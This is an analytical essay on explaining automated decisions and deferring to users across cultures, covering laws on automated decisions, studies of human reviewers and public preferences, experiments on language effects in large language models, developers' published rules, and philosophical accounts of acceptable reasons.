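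A better procedure can provide some of what people want from a human. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia compared human and AI judges in cases about a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence. People thought the human judge was fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that people could interpret. The researchers attribute the human's advantage more to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to doubts about whether the parties could state their views. By contrast, when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy, people's dislike of their fully automatic procedure stayed about the same. Legal disputes may raise different concerns from administrative decisions, so neither result settles why people want a human.

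Giving reasons can also narrow the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed letters of refusal to 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education. The letters refused an asylum seeker a transfer, a mother a daycare place and a student a place on a master's course. Some had an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When a letter gave no reason or only a general one, people rated the human decision at least about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. When it explained how the criteria applied to the individual, the gap fell to about 0.2 points.

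The same figures imply that people rated an automated refusal with an individual reason about 0.6 points fairer than a human refusal with no reason (own calculation). An authority that could make only one improvement might therefore please more people by giving individual reasons than by having a person sign the decision. But the participants were judging letters to strangers, and the mother might care less about the letter than about finding someone who could reconsider her application.

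### What the laws grant

The main laws differ less in whether they provide an explanation than in whether they guarantee a human.

| Law | Explanation | Protection against automated decisions | Is a human guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | A right not to be subject to a fully automated decision, with exceptions | Yes, on request, when the exception is a contract or consent |
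| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | None in this article | No |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An explanation, if the decision has a major effect | A right to refuse a decision made only by automated means | By implication |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | The criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secrets | A right to a review | No |
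| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | An explanation | A right to refuse, with exceptions | Not always, but reprocessing by a human is one of the remedies |

The right in Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions. An organisation may make a decision solely by automated means if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A borrower whose bank relies on either exception therefore has no right to have a human make the initial decision, but can ask for human intervention afterwards.

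The word "solely" could have made this protection easy to avoid, since a lender could have a clerk approve each score. The SCHUFA ruling makes that harder, because a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a clerk approves it. The ruling also places duties on the company that holds the details of the score.

In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice said that people need to understand an automated decision in order to exercise their rights to express a view and contest it. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of the person's data it used and how. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, one that says how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which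 then weighs the two sides' interests.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills a gap in Article 22 by covering decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the decision. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Henning and Langenbach, who cite the article under an earlier draft number, point out that the Act does not specify how to provide this explanation. Their results suggest that the choice between a general and an individual explanation matters a good deal.

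Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so people could ask for an explanation before companies had to keep the records that would make it easier to give one. The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

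China's Article 24, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and prohibits unreasonable differences in the prices companies offer different customers. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by automated means alone. The article does not specify what a human must then do, so its effect depends largely on how courts and regulators interpret it.

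The law that Brazil's Congress passed in 2018 gave people a right to have "a natural person" review an automated decision. A presidential measure removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and interfere with credit analysis. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but a company may let another program carry it out. If the company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

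South Korea's right to refuse took effect in March 2024. It does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a legal provision, though people can still ask for an explanation in those cases. Under the country's Credit Information Act, borrowers can also send a credit-scoring company information they believe counts in their favour and ask it to recalculate their score. This lets them be heard without requiring a human to make the decision. OQ could have used such a right to submit evidence about the disputed entries. Under a separate AI law, in force since January 2026, people affected by AI can obtain an explanation of the main criteria behind its output, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

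Under all these laws, individuals have to ask for an explanation or a review themselves, which could favour people who are used to questioning authority. If people with high power distance are less troubled by having no say, they may also be less likely to appeal, even when the decision is wrong. Brockner and colleagues measured commitment and satisfaction, not appeals, so this is only a possibility. A regulator could check it by comparing the people who ask for a review with those whose files are later found to contain a mistake.

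### Whether law follows public preference

Legislators do not seem to be simply responding to public opinion, because countries where people are more comfortable with AI do not consistently have weaker rights. People in China were among the least afraid of AI and among the most willing to give it new roles, yet Chinese law lets them refuse fully automated decisions. South Koreans were the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey, and they have a similar right. Brazil, where almost half of the public was mainly concerned, removed its guarantee of a human reviewer.

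In Europe the law came long before the surveys. A French law of 1978 prohibited courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and the EU adopted a general rule on automated decisions in 1995. Many Europeans still did not know what an algorithm was in 2018, so hardly anyone could have had a settled opinion on algorithms when these laws were adopted. Legislators seem to have acted on their own ideas about dignity and power, and later lawmakers elsewhere had the European text as a model. The Brazilian veto shows that businesses also had influence, since its stated reasons concerned them.

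Law and opinion do match in the UK. In 2018, its people were the least uneasy about algorithms among the six largest EU countries, and the least keen on a ban. After leaving the EU, the UK passed an act in 2025 that lets organisations automate most significant decisions, provided that people can make representations and obtain human intervention. This one match is weak evidence of a link between opinion and law, especially as the government presented the change mainly as help for business and innovation.

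Laws might also shape preferences by leading people to expect human review. The European survey took place four months after the GDPR came into effect, and support for a human second opinion was already high. The new law had little time to create that preference, although older rules and general habits of appealing to officials may have contributed. A proper test would involve asking the same questions before and after a change in the law, ideally also in a neighbouring country where the law stayed the same. South Korea in 2024 and the UK in 2025 offered good opportunities to do this.

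### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

The most serious objection to human review is that reviewers may approve almost everything the machine produces. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the employees who use it. Green proposes that, before introducing a system, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and then provide evidence that its method of oversight works.

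An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports this view. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A human reviewer required by law may therefore not look for the mistake that worries the applicant.

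Reviewers do catch some mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Information from the call and from other records gave them a basis for doubting the score.

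People affected by a decision may be unable to tell good oversight from bad. Suppose an officer checks one file in ten and spots half of the mistakes in those files. The officer would correct only 5 of every 100 wrong decisions by the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated an arrangement of this general kind about as fair as a human working alone, though they preferred an officer who checked every file. But a real applicant seldom knows how much work went into her case, and an organisation has an incentive to let her assume the review was thorough.

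Empty reasons can also reassure people. In the experiment with refusal letters, Henning and Langenbach added a sentence to some letters saying only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. This told the reader nothing about the case, yet it raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by about 0.3 points and of human decisions by about 0.4. A company that judged its review procedure by customer satisfaction could easily end up with a polite reviewer and a standard letter that doesn't explain the decision.

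Green's criticism applies most strongly to routine oversight, in which an employee sees the same data as the machine and approves a long series of outputs. A review that an applicant has asked for can be different, because she can supply facts that the machine did not have. If OQ sends proof that an entry in her file is false, the reviewer only has to check the entry and have the score recalculated, which does not require predicting defaults better than the model. Voice therefore has practical as well as emotional value, and the practical value would remain even in a country where people do not mind being denied a say.

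The reviewer must also have the information and authority to act. A loan officer who can see only a score from an outside agency cannot tell whether a false entry lowered it, and may fear the consequences of approving a borrower who later defaults. Regulators could test reviewers by inserting files with known mistakes among the ordinary cases and counting how many mistakes they correct and how many sound decisions they overturn. The number of reversals is a poor measure of success, since a reviewer could reverse decisions at random.

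## How AI assistants now explain themselves and yield to users in different cultures

Someone who asks a chat assistant for advice can ignore the advice without needing a reviewer to overturn it. The reasons the assistant gives, how sure it sounds and whether it leaves the choice to her matter more to her than formal review. Researchers have asked people in many countries what they want from AI and tested whether models respond differently depending on the user's language or country. These tests mostly concern what models recommend, and only a few touch on how models explain things.

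### Control over AI and connection with it

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theory that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from her surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see her as part of her surroundings and responding to them. Because AI is part of those surroundings, Ge and colleagues predicted that European Americans would care more about controlling it and Chinese people more about feeling connected to it. They expected African Americans, who are familiar with both outlooks, to fall in between.

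The study analysed online answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about one of six imaginary future systems, such as an AI that manages a home or helps people learn, and rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected to it. Respondents also chose one description from each of nine pairs, in which one AI had little capacity to influence people and the other had more. One pair, for example, contrasted an AI that has little autonomy with one that has autonomy. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation among respondents lay between the three groups.

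| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| More influential AI chosen, out of nine pairs | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 33% |

The groups differed least over control, the question closest to deference. Chinese respondents also wanted control, only somewhat less than the Americans did. In one of the nine pairs, respondents chose whether AI should interact with people on terms made by people or by AI. In each American group, 20% chose the AI's terms, compared with 52% of Chinese respondents. Because Chinese respondents were split almost evenly, a developer could not safely assume that a Chinese user wants an assistant to take charge.

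The 17% and 33% are much larger than the country shares in the surveys of delegation, which were mostly below 10%, partly because Ge and colleagues picked groups they expected to differ, while a survey of 35 countries includes many that resemble each other. Translation may also have contributed. Given another pair of options, 89% of Chinese respondents preferred an AI that "behaves differently across different situations" to one that behaves consistently, and the Chinese word for "consistently" may have sounded more rigid than the English one. The Chinese respondents were younger and more often male than the Americans, but adjusting for this did not remove the differences. Ge and colleagues also note that they asked about imaginary systems and do not know whether the answers predict how people treat real ones.

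### What people ask for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) uses answers to an open question, which can reveal wishes that the designers of a fixed-question survey did not think of. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions about language models and their conversations with them. It covers 1,500 English-speaking online workers who, by the researchers' count, come from 75 countries, though few are from the Global South. Respondents wrote two to five sentences as if instructing an AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these answers by the values they expressed.

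Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people asked for, at 49%. Another 19% wanted what the researchers call interpretability. Most of them meant plain or concise language, and only some wanted the AI to be open about its methods or sources. A further 18% asked for prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty, asking the user to clarify and considering several viewpoints. So relatively few people ask, unprompted, for an account of how the machine reached its answer. Some may have taken reasons for granted and not mentioned them, since people had only a few sentences and probably wrote whatever came to mind first.

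People who explained what they meant by truth wanted different kinds of support for it. Some wanted appeals to authority, such as reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted to see all sides of a question and decide for themselves, and a smaller group trusted scientific methods such as peer review. A few wanted the AI to state unpopular views. These wishes can conflict in a single answer. In one conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. An assistant that cites a health agency gives this user a good reason, but she does not accept it.

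Many more respondents wanted an AI that leaves decisions to them than one that obeys them. About 18% objected to an AI that influences its users or is biased, while less than 1% wanted such an AI. Some of those who objected said that the decision should stay with the human. 5% asked for obedience. Respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and on request. One wrote that it should never sound human unless a user asks it to.

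Answers differed somewhat between regions. Compared with otherwise similar people elsewhere, respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely to ask for prudence, Nordic respondents were 19 points more likely to want an AI they could customise, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers made no predictions in advance and tested many combinations of values and characteristics. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately. The result for Germanic Europe fits a popular idea about German scepticism towards machines, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say they are unsure how to interpret the others.

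Users say they value truth most, but they don't always choose the most accurate reply. A check of 50 conversations found 12 replies that made factual claims, and nine of those replies contained at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes. Developers commonly train models on choices like these, so this training may reward inaccurate answers.

OpenAI took a different approach and asked people to react to rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the document, and changed some rules where they disagreed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agreement was about 80%, the participants came originally from more than 50 countries,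 and one of the changes concerned political content.

High agreement with a draft is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people may approve a reasonable rule they hadn't wanted and can't approve one they aren't shown. OpenAI also had only about 20 participants per country on average, too few to learn much about differences between countries. Even so, its exercise was more international than the only similar one Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found for Anthropic, which included only US citizens.

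### The same questions in Chinese and English

A model might already adapt to users from different countries through the language they write in. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested this by giving two models questionnaires that psychologists use to compare Americans and Chinese people. The models were a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Each answered every measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

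*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in Chinese, the models attributed people's behaviour more to the situation and less to personality. They also more often rejected logically valid but absurd arguments, such as one concluding that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. The theory of analytic and holistic thought predicts these same differences in people. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT's practical advice also varied with language. It recommended an insurance slogan about "your future" in English and one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

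A model that responds to language in this way would be behaving as people sometimes do. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read about them in English. But later tests suggest that models respond to language less consistently than Lu and colleagues found.

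Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, put similar questions to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. They used at least 30 questions in each of their four main experiments, while the original study had used between 4 and 12 for many of its tasks. Language had no overall effect in any of the four experiments. It affected a few models on particular tasks, but no model showed a consistent pattern.

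This is a serious but not decisive challenge to the original finding. Lu and colleagues had not published their questions, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, which is the most relevant to explanations, Sun and Wang also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person, regardless of language. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction in English moved answers close to the Chinese pattern, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have hidden an effect of language. Even so, language affected three of the eight models in that experiment.

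Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, compared GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks, using separate image generators for two of them. They ran each task 100 times for every combination of model and language. Several results were the reverse of what human studies would predict:

- Asked which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together, East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans with the dog. On questions of this kind, the American model made more of the supposedly East Asian pairings than the Chinese model did.
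- ERNIE made fewer of these pairings in Chinese than in English.
- East Asians usually mention more of the background when they describe a picture. The models mentioned more objects in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1).

On one task, language did have the expected effect. GPT-4o and ERNIE rated possible causes of an employee's constant lateness on a scale from 1 to 7. In Chinese, they rated individual causes slightly lower than in English (4.68 against 4.74) and collective causes slightly higher (3.05 against 2.93). The shift for individual causes came from ERNIE, as language made no significant difference to GPT-4o's ratings. Both models rated individual causes higher than collective ones in both languages.

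Such results can look larger than they are when researchers express them in standard deviations, as they usually do. The gap of 0.06 points for individual causes comes to 0.23 standard deviations, which would count as a small but real effect in a study of people. But the standard deviation here, 0.28 points, measures how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same task, and people's answers vary much more. If human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same gap would be only 0.04 standard deviations. The same caution applies to Lu and Zhang's effects, which they told Dolan were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

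Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful hides the cultural patterns they learned from text. When asked in English how often a person would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. That looks more like an assistant's habit of being positive than an American or a Chinese view of happiness.

The language of a question may affect a model's answers on some topics more than it affects the model's general habits of thought. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found evidence that Chinese state media enters training data and can influence models' answers about China. Two users who ask the same question about such a topic in different languages could get different facts as well as different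 styles of reasoning, and neither would notice unless they compared answers.

### Advice on family, work and doctors

A model may not advise users the way it answers a psychologist's questionnaire. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, the user's family is pressing her to marry someone she feels nothing for. In others, the user wants to challenge a manager's decision or question a doctor's treatment.

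The models received each dilemma in the main language of each of nine countries, with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". They also received it in English with that sentence. Two other models then scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table gives averages for the three models. For comparison, the advice scored 4.23 when the dilemmas were in English and did not mention a country.

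| Country | Own language, country not stated | Own language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
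| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Writing in another language made little difference for most countries. The exception was Hindi, which had nearly the same effect as writing in English and mentioning India. Naming the country usually mattered more, making advice in the user's own language more collectivist for seven of the nine countries, most of all for Mexico, China and Nigeria. The Nigerian scores in the last two columns are a useful check because they came from identical prompts and differ by only 0.01.

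When the user named her country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in her own language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not differ significantly between the two languages. These effects are small, but they again suggest that language does not shift all models' advice in the same direction.

Jeripity Venkata found that the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey in the same countries, and concluded that the models impose Western values. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. In Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributed to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But the survey benchmark is unreliable. On attitudes to authority, for example, it puts China at exactly 1.00 and Mexico at exactly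 5.00. Jeripity Venkata explained these scores as national averages at the ends of the survey's scale, but an average can only reach an end if every respondent gives that answer. Japan's score is exactly 5.00 for both divorce and religion, so the Japanese result may be an artefact of the benchmark.

The scores for the advice itself don't depend on this benchmark, and they do show an emphasis on personal choice. One of the scoring models also rated how much the advice stressed the user's autonomy, and the three assistants averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. Emphasis on family averaged 2.8.

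Another explanation, however, is that in many of the dilemmas the user has already said what she wants. The wife whose husband expects her to stop working adds that she does not want to give up her career, and the student whose parents chose his degree says that he hates it. A model that supports them may be deferring to the user and not to Western values. Researchers could separate the two by adding a version in which the user leans towards the family's view, such as a wife who wants to stop working although her friends disapprove. If the models still told her to keep her job, that would be much stronger evidence of an individualist bias.

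All three models tended to recommend caution to the user who wanted to challenge a manager, but gave more individualist advice to the one who doubted a doctor. This contrast is fairly reliable because the study compares both dilemmas with the same survey question. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models learned caution from professional advice texts, which often tell employees to respect the hierarchy. But the employee says that objecting could seriously damage her career, whereas the patient mentions no such penalty, so careful advisers might treat the two differently whatever they thought of authority.

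Adapting answers to a user's stated country could help users or stereotype them. An Indian woman who asks about an arranged marriage may want advice that takes her parents' feelings seriously, or she may have turned to a machine because everyone around her already does. Country explains only a small part of people's attitudes to AI, and if the same is true of attitudes to family, a model can infer little from "I am from India" about which kind of advice she wants.

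### Length, doubt and giving in

There is less evidence on the form of models' answers than on their content. Tests by Hu and colleagues hint that answers may be longer in English, where the models mentioned more objects when describing pictures and used more emotional words when asked about their ideal state. But neither task asked for an explanation, and a model could write more without giving more reasons.

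The findings on doubt depend on what counts as a hedge. Dolan reports that Lu and colleagues found their models more often answered in Chinese that something depends on the situation, or gave a range of scores instead of one. GPT-4o's frequent Japanese hedges, described earlier, were mostly a matter of phrasing. A user who reads "it depends on whether you have savings" learns what to check, but she learns much less from "perhaps". An assistant could therefore sound equally tentative in two languages but be more informative in one of them.

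None of these experiments can show whether models give in more readily in some languages, because each exchange ended once the model had answered, and no user ever objected. Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4's response to a stated country a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But a user who mentions her country has not asked for any particular answer. A proper test would let the model answer a factual question correctly and then have the user insist, equally politely in each language, that it was wrong. Researchers would count how often the model abandoned the right answer. They would also need cases where the user was right, because a model that never gives in is no better at judging objections than one that always does.

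### What the developers' rules say

Users can't tell from a single answer whether a model's behaviour is deliberate. Published rules help because they let people compare what a model does with what its developer intended. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a reference the public can use to understand and criticise its approach, and as a guide for its training and testing. The company has revised the spec repeatedly since the first version in 2024.

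OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists a change made on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". An assistant can defer to a user's judgement about her own life and still correct her factual mistakes. If she asks whether to borrow from her brother because banks never lend to people with a past default, the assistant can correct her belief about banks and leave the decision to her. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which fits one of the more common requests from PRISM respondents, that assistants admit uncertainty.

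Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having an AI judge possible answers against written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss the list of principles it published in 2023, which drew partly on the UN's declaration of human rights. To take account of other cultures, Anthropic included an instruction to prefer answers less likely to seem "harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". This instruction gave no guidance on which reasons such an audience would find convincing. It also treated everyone outside the West as one audience, although people in Japan and India, for example, differ widely in how much they fear AI.

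Researchers cannot easily tell how far such rules produce the behaviour they observe. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's individualist advice reflects principles of personal autonomy in Anthropic's training. But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained under different rules, gave equally individualist advice. The two companies' models may resemble each other because they learned from similar English-language text, or because the people who rated their answers during training had similar values. If so, rewriting one sentence about non-Western audiences would change little unless the developer also changed the examples and ratings the model learns from.

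## How a model used worldwide should explain and defer by default

A developer could write its model's defaults so that a user in Seoul gets a different kind of reason from a user in Chicago. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Groups of people differ in the reasons they accept.
- A reason should be acceptable to the person who receives it.
- A user's country or language shows which group she belongs to.

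If all of these are true, a model's defaults should follow country or language.

Hardly any studies have tested the claim about groups on reasons given by machines. Research on how people explain one another's behaviour gives it some support, though results vary by case. Dong and colleagues hope their 20-country survey will help designers avoid one-size-fits-all approaches centred on Western values. Countries did differ in the traits, such as warmth or tolerance, that people wanted in a good doctor or judge, but country accounts for only very roughly 2% to 9% of the variation in these requirements (own calculation, using the same method as for fear). Groups probably differ in the reasons they accept, but people within each group probably differ much more.

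### What "acceptable" has to mean

The idea that a reason should be acceptable to its recipient has a long history in philosophy, and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases his account of right and wrong on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. An objection is reasonable only if it remains strong when weighed against other people's objections. If a rule burdens me but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I can't reasonably reject the rule, even if I dislike it.

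The American philosopher John Rawls asks how citizens who disagree about religion and morality can justify laws to one another. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) describes public justification as "argument addressed to others". The speaker starts from premises she accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept, and reaches conclusions she thinks they could also reasonably accept. A lender that tells OQ whatever will calm her fails this test even if she is satisfied, because the lender does not believe its own premises.

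Rawls also allows people to argue from beliefs they do not share, which he calls conjecture. Someone without a religion might try to show a religious neighbour that his own faith supports toleration. Rawls requires the speaker to be sincere and to say openly that she is not asserting the premises herself. A chat assistant could meet this condition by telling a devout user, "If you follow your church's teaching on debt, this loan looks hard to defend." It would fail to if it wrote as though it belonged to the church.

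The argument for adapting by country uses "acceptable" in two senses. Scanlon and Rawls are concerned with reasons that people could reasonably accept, while the evidence about groups concerns reasons that people do accept. The argument fails if we use either sense throughout. Groups may well differ in which reasons they do accept, but it is not true that a reason should be one its recipient does accept. That rule would oblige an assistant to find a more agreeable answer for the user who dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. It is plausible that a reason should be one its recipient could reasonably accept, but the surveys do not show that groups differ in what they could reasonably accept.

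Writers on the justification of laws have faced the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that most of them reject actual agreement as the test because people can withhold it out of laziness, selfishness or confusion. They instead ask what a person would accept if she were better informed and reasoned better, which they call idealisation. But a perfectly informed and rational version of a user might have so little in common with her that she would have no reason to care what that version thought. Some philosophers therefore prefer a moderate idealisation, which assumes only adequate information and reasoning.

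Moderate idealisation suits a chat assistant well. By this standard, a reason is good if the user could come to see it as good, starting from her own values, given the relevant facts and some time to think. The standard keeps what is right in the cultural argument, that a reason has to connect with something its recipient cares about.

Another question is whether different people may get different reasons for the same thing. Philosophers who favour consensus want everyone to share the reasons for a law, while those who favour convergence allow each person to have her own. Trade is an everyday example of convergence, since two people who swap apples for bananas can have different reasons for doing so. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends convergence as a way to justify laws. The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that it permits insincerity, because people could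 offer one another reasons that they themselves think are bad.

A machine can vary its justifications from user to user more freely than its explanations. An assistant could advise one user to see a debt adviser because it would protect her credit record, and another because it would spare his parents worry, and both justifications can be sound. Explanations of a lender's refusals can differ in detail and wording, but they all have to be consistent with what the lender's software did.

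These theories do not apply equally to everything a machine might tell someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* says that public reason concerns rules that claim authority over people, and most defenders of the idea have state coercion in mind. The idea clearly applies to a refusal of welfare benefits, but less clearly to a private loan decision, and less still to a chatbot's advice about a user's brother, which the user is free to ignore. Scanlon's account is broader because it covers what people owe one another in general, including how a company treats the people who use its products.

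### What country and language reveal

The language of a user's question is often poor evidence even of which country it concerns. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on.

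With no added instructions, models from American developers used Chinese rules in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4% of their answers to English ones. For models from Chinese developers, the figures were 62% and 8%. English prompts more often led to a general answer or a comparison of several countries. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used American rules. The prompts were bare phrases, and real questions would often contain more clues about the country. But all seven models showed the same pattern, which would mislead a Chinese speaker who lives in Germany and has just lost her job.

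Language is also a weak guide to opinions when many countries share it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that prompting a model in a country's language reproduced that country's opinions better when no other country used the language. When prompted in Spanish, a model may express an average of opinions across Spanish-speaking countries, which may not match opinion in Mexico or Spain.

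A user's country largely settles which benefits law applies, which office handles an appeal and which number to call in an emergency. The country share for such facts would be far above the few per cent found for attitudes to AI. So a model has good reason to find out a user's country before explaining her rights, but little reason to infer from it which arguments she will find convincing. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the user's location when it matters, or state at the start which country's rules an answer assumes.

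### How much a country default could gain

Suppose each user has an ideal answer length, or an ideal amount of detail in an explanation. Call the variance of these ideals between countries *B* and the variance within countries *W*. A default set at the world average misses the user's ideal by an expected squared error of *B* + *W*. A default set at each country's average removes the differences between countries and leaves *W*. The share of the error it removes is therefore

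*B* ÷ (*B* + *W*),

which is simply the country share of variance. If that share is 2%, as in the survey of OECD countries, a country default removes 2% of the squared error. If it is 8%, as in the 35-country survey, it removes 8%. Squaring makes the gain look larger than a user would find it. The typical miss, which is the square root of these figures, shrinks by only 1% and 4%.

The developer could instead have the model ask users what will suit them. People do not always know, so suppose their answers are very unreliable, with an error variance as large as the variance between users. Adopting such an answer outright would be no better than using the world average. But moving only halfway from the world average towards the answer would halve the squared error, because a quarter of the original error remains and the unreliable answer adds another quarter. The table sets the error of the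 world average at 100 (own calculations).

| What the model goes by | Error if the country share is 2% | Error if the country share is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The world average | 100 | 100 |
| The country's average | 98 | 92 |
| Halfway from the world average to the user's unreliable answer | 50 | 50 |
| Halfway from the country's average to the same answer | 49.5 | 48 |

Even a very unreliable answer from a user is far more informative than her country, and once she has answered, her country adds almost nothing. Suppose the model weights each answer by its reliability. If country explains 8% of the variance between users, the error variance in their answers would have to be 11.5 times the total variance between users before asking was no more informative than knowing the country. If country explains 2%, it would have to be 49 times.

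The shares in this calculation come from surveys about letting machines decide, but nobody has measured the share for kinds of reason. That share could be higher, though even the 15% reached by leaving out some of the noise in the 35-country survey is far below what a rough answer can achieve. Asking also takes the user's time, so a model should ask only when the answer would noticeably change its reply.

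A country default can also do harm. The calculation assumes that the developer knows each country's true average. If the country share is 8%, a developer whose estimates are typically wrong by more than 0.28 standard deviations would do better to use the world average for everyone. At 2%, the limit is 0.14. A developer that relied on stereotypes could easily exceed either limit.

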